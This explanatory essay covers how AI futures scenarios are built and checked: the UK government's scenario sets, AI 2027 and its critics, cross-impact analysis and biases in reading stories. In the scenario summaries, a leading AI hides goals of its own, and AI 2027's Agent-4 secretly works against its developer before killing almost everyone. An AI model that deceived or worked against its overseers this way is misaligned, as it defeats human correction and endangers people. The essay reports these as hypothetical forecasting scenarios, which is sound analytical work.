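Experts voted on the UK's 13 surviving combinations to help find five that were diverse and interesting. Voting is an awkward way to get diversity because people vote for scenarios individually, so the five most popular could easily resemble one another.

The Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios have one such gap. The office scored none of them above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so a department couldn't use the set to test how its policy would work if countries cooperated closely. The team deliberately left out largely benign futures. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need new policies, and the scenarios included no new UK government policies.

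The Centre for Future Generations grouped its combinations around situations it considered essential, such as rivalry between the US and China. It then gave a variation in one more factor its own scenario only if the change would alter what a policymaker should conclude.

A finished scenario also has to explain how the world gets from today to the chosen end. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, tells its stories year by year, and some share an opening until one event separates them. In a scenario called Plateau, an invented company, FrontierAI, has by 2027 staked everything on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI spreads through everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, a research group removes that model's safeguards in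 December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

Writers also have to settle questions that the axes leave open. In two of the UK's 2026 scenarios, AI replaces so many workers that only half of them find new jobs. In one, economic growth falls because consumers have less to spend and profits go abroad. In the other, the economy grows quickly because of an investment boom and spending by the rich. No axis determines which of these happens, so a treasury using the scenarios should treat the growth figures as a further assumption.

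### The UK's 2026 scenarios

For the new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties, mostly under new names, and split off labour displacement as a sixth. It did this after comments from reviewers, to separate how widely people use AI from how that use affects jobs. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the limits of what it considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means considerably better AI than today's.

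| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, organisations limit what AI may do, and few jobs have gone | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but open models have nearly caught up and attackers use them freely | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people still supervise it, and the economy is booming | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
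| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI has replaced many office workers, and most of the profit goes abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the leading system hides goals of its own | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the scenarios themselves. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

Slow Burn replaces the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to prove a clear disappointment. Even if models improved more slowly, companies would find new uses for the ones they had. Open Frontier is based on AI "Wild West", with less capable AI and more about the benefits of open models. Transformation Economy develops the old workforce scenario. Take-Off merges Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which both dealt with AI pursuing the wrong goals. The Office added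 one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

According to the Office, the 2026 set uses the same methodology as the first one, but its account of the update describes no new elimination or vote. The team kept the old framework but reviewed the uncertainties, rewrote the evidence and the axes, replaced one scenario and tested the drafts on experts. Starting again would have been a lot of work, since six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations and 60 pairwise judgements, or 15,625 and 375 with five values per axis. Keeping the framework also makes it easier for departments to update work they did with the first set. The drawback is that nobody seems to have compared the new scenarios with the alternatives they displaced.

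The merger behind Take-Off left a gap that such a comparison might have revealed. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. The 2026 set has no scenario in which the most capable AI is openly available, or in which very capable AI is little used. The Office lists part of this gap among its limitations, acknowledging that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used and that law, culture or restricted access could prevent that.

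It also names other limitations. It focuses on technology and politics, so it barely covers loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs. Shortages of energy and computing power could limit the use of AI in many of the futures. Public trust might matter more than almost anything else, particularly if distrust pushed the government to intervene, but the scenarios can't show this because they contain no new UK policy.

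### Other ways to generate scenarios

The simplest alternative is to vary one factor. Convergence Analysis cites three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek that differ in when AGI arrives: in about five years, in about twenty, or with business continuing as usual. These are easy to remember, and a planner can test a policy against all three. But they don't help a competition regulator, who might need one policy if a single company reaches AGI in five years and a very different one if ten companies do.

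A two-by-two grid adds a second axis. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines advances in AI with the development of workers' skills to get four futures for 2030. The four fit on one slide and are easy to compare. The second axis can also reverse a conclusion. Convergence Analysis points out that someone who would normally want AGI to arrive later might prefer it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy. Every other factor still has to stay constant or change with one of the two axes.

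Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could enforce its competition law against AI developers, used five factors, including the speed of development and the number of competing developers. Four factors had three values and one had six:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations

Assessing each factor separately reduced the job to 18 values. This takes little work and examines every factor properly, but it can't detect effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, rapid progress might be harmless to enforcement when dozens of firms compete but ruinous when there are only two.

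The expert survey by Kilian and colleagues had 15 million possible combinations of factors, too many to review one by one. Morphological analysis reduced them to four scenarios, which the researchers named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". The method keeps far more detail than a grid and accounts for the links between factors. However, it finds futures that groups of experts already expect, and a good scenario set should include at least one that they don't.

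Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, replaces the yes-or-no judgment on each pair with a score. Experts rate how strongly each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. For each combination, planners add up the scores that every possible state of a factor receives from the selected states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if the selected state of every factor has the highest total.

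Suppose, using invented scores, that rapid AI progress gives +2 to wide adoption and −2 to narrow adoption, while poor security gives −3 to wide and +3 to narrow. Wide adoption totals −1 and narrow adoption +1, so a story with rapid progress, poor security and wide adoption fails because narrow adoption scores higher. Adding an arms race that gives +2 to wide adoption and −2 to narrow changes the totals to +1 and −1, and wide adoption passes the test. Similarly, in Take-Off, fear of falling behind leads governments and companies to adopt a system they have reason to distrust. A team that judged pairs in isolation might have rejected the scenario because poor security and wide adoption look incompatible.

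Scoring takes more effort than pairwise elimination. Influence can run in both directions, so five two-valued factors need 80 scores instead of 40 verdicts. The totals can also look more exact than the guesses behind them. For a small team with one decision to make, a grid is probably enough, provided its members write down what they left out. A government that wants one set of scenarios for a dozen departments needs more axes and a systematic way to handle the combinations.

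### Which uncertainties other teams chose

The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits; in Big AI, a few companies dominate; in Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development; in Arms Race, the US and China engage in state-backed competition; and in Take-off, automated research produces AI far beyond human ability. The Centre's first draft of Arms Race ended in war, but its expert reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so it wrote both endings. The Centre generated the scenarios from the nine factors and uses a grid only to present them to readers. The grid's axes are the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, and the Centre warns that the placements are approximate.

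*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has several variations.

*Foresight on AI*, by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, starts from daily life. It sets some of its scenes in 2035, mostly assumes that AI is everywhere, and explores how this affects privacy, relationships and people's chances of getting a mistake corrected. In one comic strip, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats and is instantly rejected each time. Her brother often minds her son while she works nights, and she never finds out that her landlord's software has marked her down for frequent night-time visitors. This story needs no great advance in AI, but it would be hard to derive from the UK's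 six axes.

AI capability is the only uncertainty included in all four sets, though it stays mostly in the background in the Canadian one. The UK team and the Centre also both include open models, safety and relations between countries. Only the UK team has an axis for how widely people use AI, while the Centre alone has separate factors for AI's ability to speed up its own development and the size of the leading developer's advantage. Privacy and personal relationships are central only in the Canadian set. The treatment of job losses shows how much the intended readers matter. The UK team gave job losses their own axis for departments that worry about employment, whereas the Centre had rejected them as a consequence of other things.

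The overlap between the UK, OECD and Centre sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence both advised on the Centre's scenarios and the UK's 2026 set. A planner who already has the UK set and wants to check it against another would probably learn most from the Canadian one.

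### Signs of a poor set

If one scenario is clearly the one everyone wants, officials are likely to plan for it and treat the rest as warnings. Augmented Growth carries this risk because it combines an economic boom, reliable AI and stable employment. It also depends on safety standards shared by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, even though the Government Office for Science meant to leave UK policy out. A department that tested a proposed safety standard against Augmented Growth would find something like it already in force. The scenario is better suited to another exercise the Office recommends, in which officials start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that could lead to it.

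A moderate middle scenario causes a similar problem. If three scenarios put AGI five years away, twenty years away and not in sight, many readers will settle on twenty as the sensible forecast and stop reading. An even number of scenarios helps a little, though a reader of the OECD's four can still treat the "continues" scenario as the default. The UK's 2026 set works better because a reader who picks the middle still has to plan for two different futures. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same middle score for capability, but they are four points apart on cooperation, and unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

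Events can also rule out one end of an axis. In 2023 the UK team thought that AI in 2030 might still only respond to requests. By 2026 the Office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the old low end was no longer possible. The first set is dated January 2024 but came out 15 months later, when some of it may already have been out of date. The Centre for Future Generations had the same problem during an eight-month project. While it was still revising, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive open models, and it rewrote an ending of Take-off to include a wider range of developers. Measurable thresholds like the Centre's make such changes easier to notice, because a planner can check every few months whether the world has crossed one.

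## Writing one detailed story of the future

The UK government's team and the Centre for Future Generations each divided their effort among five scenarios. Other teams put all their effort into a single story, their best guess at what will happen.

The best-known forecast story about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Eli Lifland explains the choice to write a story in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026). He says many people were claiming that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A specific story gives critics something to disagree with and helps people who find it convincing decide what to work on first. Lifland also thinks readers are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and more likely to feel that the problem is real. Because the story includes dates, anyone can later check it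 against events. This is hard to do with a set of scenarios, because its authors never said which one they expected.

A ministry that has only a forecast story has tested its plans against just one future, and that future is improbable because the story is so detailed. Lifland describes the aim as making the story as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail.

### Advancing in short steps

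Writers start from trends they can measure today, such as spending on chips, and extend them by a few months. Then they ask what each actor would do next, given what that actor knows on that date. Those actions would change the situation, so the writers adjust the trends before moving on to the next period.

In the first six months of the transport ministry's story about its ports, AI models become good enough to find a flaw in the software that most container terminals share. The supplier prepares an update, but the terminals put off installing it until after the Christmas peak, and a criminal gang buys the flaw from the person who found it. At the start of the next period, the gang has access to the systems of three terminals and the ministry is still unaware. A writer who had jumped straight to the closed port would probably have missed the Christmas delay, which the ministry could shorten.

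Some decisions in the story could easily go either way, and the choice would change later events. Writers should mark these branch points and note what would determine each decision. They can then write a second ending from the most important branch point without redoing everything before it.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step produces a story that is too quiet, as Lifland points out. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some major shock. "No shock" is then the best guess for every single month, but over 30 months the chance of at least one shock is:

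1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

A story with no shocks is less likely than one with some. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few, though he adds that critics would have attacked any particular one as absurd.

The supporting numbers belong in an appendix, with their ranges and sources, so that a reader can check them without searching the story. Some are also easy to change late. *AI 2027* could change its figures for computing power after the story was written, but moving the arrival of advanced AI by a year would have meant rewriting much of it.

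### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he had worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

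Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies as events unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 these models make its progress on algorithms 50% faster. China merges its AI companies into one national effort, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model. By March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and secretly works against the company. Safety researchers find signs of this, and in October someone leaks their memo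 to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when China is only two months behind.

The story splits into two endings here. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Robot factories multiply over the next two years, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and its AI turns out to share human goals.

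The team wrote the race ending first. It added the other to show what success might look like, and because it feared that a single ending would seem overconfident. Lifland says they spent some time trying to write a version in which solving the safety problem took much longer than a few months, but gave up because they couldn't make the necessary international politics believable. Step-by-step writing uncovers this sort of problem because the team had to say who would agree to wait and why. In the ending they published, even the people who slow down can't be confident that it will work.

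### The timeline model and its critics

The website includes five research supplements on computing power, security, AI goals, the timeline to a "superhuman coder", and the speed of progress after that. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply.

One of the two methods in the timeline supplement extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80% of the time. The model starts at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for *n* doublings is:

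t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Lifland put the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Steady doubling takes 73 months, and the faster curve takes 37. These figures leave out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up its own development.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), is the most detailed criticism of this model. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the faster curve passes every time horizon within 45 months, whatever its starting point. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, it would need about 36 extra doublings to reach the ten-year threshold, but these would delay its arrival by less than eight months. A Reddit user who tried this starting value in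 the full simulation found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the same threshold would be 51 months away instead of 37. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal found little justification for it. One argument for it was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would, if anything, make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

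In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters admitted several errors. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters still defend the faster-than-exponential curve. They argue that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% probability.

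That argument gives a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when, or by how much per doubling. Lifland acknowledges that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. For the newer model, he estimated how much harder some tasks are than others and fitted the curve mainly to those estimates, so much of the result still depends on intuition.

The other dispute is about whether anyone should use such a model, and titotal objects most to people basing life decisions on it. The forecasters reply that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". *The practical value of flawed models* argues similarly while accepting much of the technical criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with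 past data.

The corrections moved the model's median by 27 months, but the story's dates stayed the same. Lifland's account explains why. The 2027 date was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing, and they finished the timeline forecast late, mainly to explain their reasoning. The date is therefore best treated as the judgement of a few well-informed people, and the model as an explanation of that judgement rather than independent evidence for it.

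### The record so far

Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It went year by year through the next five years of AI and correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power for each one, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports.

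Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the story's wrong predictions. The story put the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI matched good human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten is Scott Alexander's blog, so this is a friendly review. The story's record is still impressive, but it is only one story, and people paid attention to its author partly because its predictions had gone well.

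The newer story has been graded more formally. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the leading company in the story reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about one-third.

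The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders chose the method that gave the lower score because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than direct measures of ability.

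OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. They were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website, but that curve contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, although the graders admit that some were already true when they published the story. One exception was OpenBrain's predicted lead of three to nine months over its American rivals, since the actual lead was closer to zero to two months.

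A note in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The August figure isn't directly comparable with February's because the graders had dropped some older predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result. Part of the apparent improvement may come from that change.

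They also had to estimate some of the results themselves. The hardest to estimate was uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, the AI Futures Project decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. If the story had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3, a grader could score the pace as perfect because the rise was the same, or as zero because uplift had only reached the story's starting point.

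Outside checks are more limited. A discussion of the grading on the blog Second Thoughts relied largely on the project's own scores. One participant quoted a revenue score of 80%, and a reply from the project's side explained that this was an average of revenue and valuation, and that revenue was ahead of prediction. A sceptic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, allows a clearer test because it predicts the opposite outcome. It says that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened.

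At 75% of the story's pace, the August update projects that AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers in mid-2027. At 60%, the date moves to early 2028. These dates assume that reality is following the story's path at a different speed, but one failed prediction suggests otherwise. In the story, China begins merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026, and the August update reports no sign of this. Predictions based on trends have been fairly accurate, whereas this one depended on a government's decision.

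*AI 2027* had similarly warned that its forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because it largely extended straight lines for those years. The conflict with Agent-4 and the arrival of superintelligence come later, so an accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue is very little evidence that the scenario is right about them.

### False precision and the race

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding AI in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. By July its net approval rating is −35%. Nobody can predict such things that precisely, and the numbers may give readers too much confidence in the rest of the story. In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies makes the more serious charge that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that don't contain evidence for its predictions.

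AI 2027 is deliberately specific, on the grounds that vague claims are impossible to check. It also warns that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. But a reader who sees "200,000" in the story has to remember that warning from several pages earlier. Printing a range beside the important numbers would help.

The title caused a similar problem because it names only one year. Lifland says that it made people focus on the exact year more than the team had anticipated. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, if AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive later.

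Another worry is that a story about an AI race may encourage one. An official who reads about China stealing Agent-2 could conclude that the United States should move faster. AI 2027 states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is accuracy. Nearly everyone dies in its race ending, which also gives readers a reason not to race.

The slowdown ending is more open to the criticism. The United States keeps its lead, a pause of a few months is enough, and the American AI turns out safe while the Chinese one doesn't. A reader could easily take that as a plan for winning narrowly. Lifland's admission that the people in this ending couldn't be confident of success is an important correction, and the story should include it at the moment when they decide. Officials may not read a story the way it was intended, so a team with a similar one should ask a few test readers what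 they would do after each ending.

### Which details carry the argument

A story's conclusion depends on only some of its details. The others make the story easier to follow but can also make it seem more likely than it is. As they draft, writers should mark the claims the conclusion depends on, for example by putting each in a numbered note with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. *AI 2027* does some of this in boxes that explain the reasoning behind major steps.

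Readers can delete a detail and check whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion of the race ending, for example, might be that a company under competitive pressure will keep using an AI it has reason to distrust until people lose control.

| Detail to delete | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|
| The biological weapon in 2030 | Yes. People have lost control years earlier. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. |
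| Agent-4's particular goals | Yes, provided that they conflict with human goals. Lifland recalls giving the story's specific version perhaps 10% or 20%. |
| The year 2027 | Mostly. The same events could happen in 2035, but governments would have longer to prepare. |
| AI that reasons in a form people can't read | Only in part. The authors say that readable reasoning would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic". |
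| About nine months from superhuman coding to superintelligence | Doubtful. Over ten years, researchers would have many more chances to find the fault and governments to respond. |

The last row deserves the most scrutiny. Lifland told AXRP that his median for this step was two years, with about a 20% chance of it taking ten years or more. A planner who wants to know whether the story's warning applies should therefore study what controls the speed of this step before debating details such as the company's name or the size of its data centre.

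Deleting one detail at a time can mislead when two details have the same effect on the plot. Without China's theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain might still refuse to pause because an American rival is close behind, and the February grading found the American companies even closer together than in the story. Without the American rival, the Chinese one would be reason enough. Each detail seems unimportant when deleted alone, but if both are deleted, the committee has much less reason to keep Agent-4 running. A reader can catch this by also deleting every source of competitive pressure at once.

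## How subjective judgement enters, and how to check it

Scenario builders make many choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Deleting details from a finished story shows which of them the conclusion depends on, but not what the builders left out from the start. Readers must also judge how seriously to take the scenario, and experiments suggest that a well-told story can distort that judgement.

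### The builders' choices

Researchers have looked especially closely at the climate scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2000. The report contained four "storylines" about how the world's population, economy and technology might develop over the century. Modelling teams turned these into figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which climate researchers used for years afterwards.

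Judgement first enters when a team chooses which uncertainties to include, because a factor that nobody lists can't differ between scenarios. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, which describes her doctoral research on these storylines, Schweizer recommends treating energy and emissions policy as a separate factor. When she gave global environmental policy more influence over the energy system, the futures with the lowest emissions became much more internally consistent. A team that left policy in the background might have dismissed those futures as incoherent.

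The team also has to decide how far apart the ends of each uncertainty should be. Schweizer worked out her own range for American electricity demand in 2050 by documenting reasons why it could be very high or very low. At the high end, plug-in hybrid cars added about 40% to a simple projection of past use, extra air conditioning about 10% and heat pumps about 8%. At the low end, greater efficiency avoided 40% of the expected demand. Official forecasts from 2008 and 2009 gave a much narrower range. Some of the difference is to be expected because they looked ahead only to 2030, but they also allowed for very little technological change.

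The transport ministry could make the same mistake with its port scenarios. If its experts say that a terminal can run on paper records for two days to a week, nobody will write the scenario in which the staff have never used paper records and the terminal stops within an hour.

Scenario builders then decide which futures are plausible and relevant enough to keep. Other forecasters had written stories of economic breakdown and ethnic conflict, but the IPCC left such futures out. It reasoned that emissions might be low in a collapsing world and that people there would have more immediate problems than the climate. This is sensible for a report on emissions, but a defence ministry that used the same set would be missing the futures it worries about most.

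Finally, the team picks the few scenarios it will publish. The IPCC treated its four storylines as equally possible and called none of them central, which makes it harder for planners to settle on a favourite. But readers of any such set can't tell whether the team rejected another story because it was unlikely, off the subject, or similar to one they already had.

### Would another team write the same scenarios?

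If the evidence alone determined a scenario set, two competent teams with the same material would produce roughly the same one. Few researchers have tested this. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz made a small attempt in 2009, using the interviews and lists of factors from a completed project on the future of civil society. With a group of volunteers, they put this material through four methods:

- a two-by-two grid;
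- causal layered analysis, which looks beneath events for the beliefs and myths that support them;
- the Manoa approach, which follows several emerging changes a long way forward and looks at how they interact;
- scenario archetypes, which fit the material to standard story shapes such as growth or collapse.

The methods produced different stories and insights, and participants had quite different experiences of them. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a set of notes from an arts and research network, quotes Curry and Schultz's remark that little of the literature compares what different methods reveal.

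Their exercise suggests that the choice of method matters, but it can't show how much, because it was one exploratory comparison and some of the differences may come from who took part in each session. Separating the two effects would require several teams for each method. In the meantime, Koessler and Schuett are probably right to advise AI developers to combine several risk assessment techniques.

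A proper test would also need a benchmark, because two teams will agree on some scenarios by luck. Suppose that both teams start from the 13 combinations that survived the UK's checks in 2023, and that each picks five at random. There are 1,287 possible sets of five. On average, the two teams would share:

5 × 5 / 13 ≈ 1.9 scenarios

Two teams choosing at random would share at least three scenarios about 25% of the time, and at least four about 3% of the time. If two real teams had three in common, that would therefore be weak evidence that they chose on similar grounds. Four in common would be fairly good evidence, though those grounds could include a shared prejudice.

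*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) uses cross-impact balance analysis to check the consistency of the four climate storylines, without needing a second team to write new ones. The method can also rank every other combination of assumptions by its consistency, including combinations that nobody has written up.

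The four storylines varied widely in consistency. According to Schweizer, some described trends that would reinforce themselves over the long term, while others described unstable worlds that would soon turn into something else. The set also had too few futures with very heavy use of fossil fuels. Some such futures were perfectly consistent and highly robust to changes in her individual judgements, even though their emissions might exceed anything in the original report.

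This analysis also depends on somebody's scores, and a consistent future isn't necessarily a likely one. But because the scores are written down, a critic who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the result still holds. Schweizer adds that measured emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. That fits her finding, although a few years of data are weak evidence about a whole century. In *Telling better stories*, a comment on the study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concludes that the method should be useful for constructing the next round of climate scenarios.

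The UK's 2026 AI scenarios would be easy to check in the same way. A second team could start from the published scores and would only need to add its judgements of how the six uncertainties affect one another.

### Are numbers less subjective?

Quantifying a scenario also takes judgement, though people often ask for numbers because they consider scenarios subjective. The IPCC acknowledges that the teams modelling the climate scenarios had to interpret the storylines before quantifying them, and that this involved a good deal of subjectivity. Some teams gave the same storyline similar populations and economies in 2100 but different paths for getting there. Others deliberately tried different population and growth figures. The IPCC found that even scenarios with the same assumptions about population and growth varied considerably.

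Experts use similar judgement when they estimate a probability. An expert who gives criminals a 7% chance of closing a port has probably imagined a few ways they could do it and considered how hard each would be. A scenario writer does much the same thing but doesn't have to commit to a figure.

A numerical forecast can be scored later, which is an important difference from most scenario sets. Schweizer cites a finding that long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been nearly 75% too high on average. Forecasters can learn from an error that large and adjust their next estimates. Dated stories such as *AI 2027* can be scored and learned from in the same way.

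Scoring forecasts only helps if the outcome is known in time to be useful. The experts and superforecasters who couldn't agree on the chance of human extinction by 2100 will wait decades for a score. Until then, their percentages are as hard to verify as a scenario, and a percentage without reasons gives a critic less to examine, since a scenario can at least be checked for contradictions as soon as it is published.

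Scenario analysis is subjective, but so are expert probabilities. To judge whether an event will happen within a couple of years, planners should ask experts for a probability and record it. For an event in 2060, they will learn more from the experts' reasons than from the number.

### How stories mislead their readers

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The others estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen.

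Relations can break down with or without an invasion, so the suspension alone has to be at least as likely as both events together. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension. Two other pairs of questions gave the same pattern:

| Event to occur in 1983 | Who estimated it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
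| The superpowers suspend relations (cause: an invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that mentioning a cause, such as an invasion, leads people to consider an easier question, which is how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion. The high answer then raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

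No forecaster in this experiment saw both questions, so none gave contradictory answers. The people who read only about the suspension may also have forgotten Poland, making their 0.14% estimate too low. In that case, the story helped its readers by reminding them of a cause. But a planner who reads one detailed scenario cannot tell whether it has corrected an estimate that was too low or inflated one that was about right.

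The effect matters more in a long story, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Suppose that a story about the port has ten steps, from the discovery of the software flaw to the empty shelves, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Each step seems very likely when the reader reaches it, but the whole story probably won't happen. Each step would need a probability of about 93% for the whole story to have a 50% chance of happening.

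The 80% has to be the chance of a step given everything that has happened before it. If a gang has already entered three terminals unnoticed, the ministry's monitoring must be poor, and the gang is more likely to get into a fourth than it seemed at the start. Someone who estimates each step as though it stood alone can end up with an overall probability that is far too low.

The 11% is also the chance of the story, and not of its ending. Suppose that ten independent stories all end with a closed port, and that each has the same chance of happening. The chance of at least one of them is:

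1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios leads people to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A sceptic makes this mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one AI disaster scenario and concluding that AI disaster is unlikely.

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to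 predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

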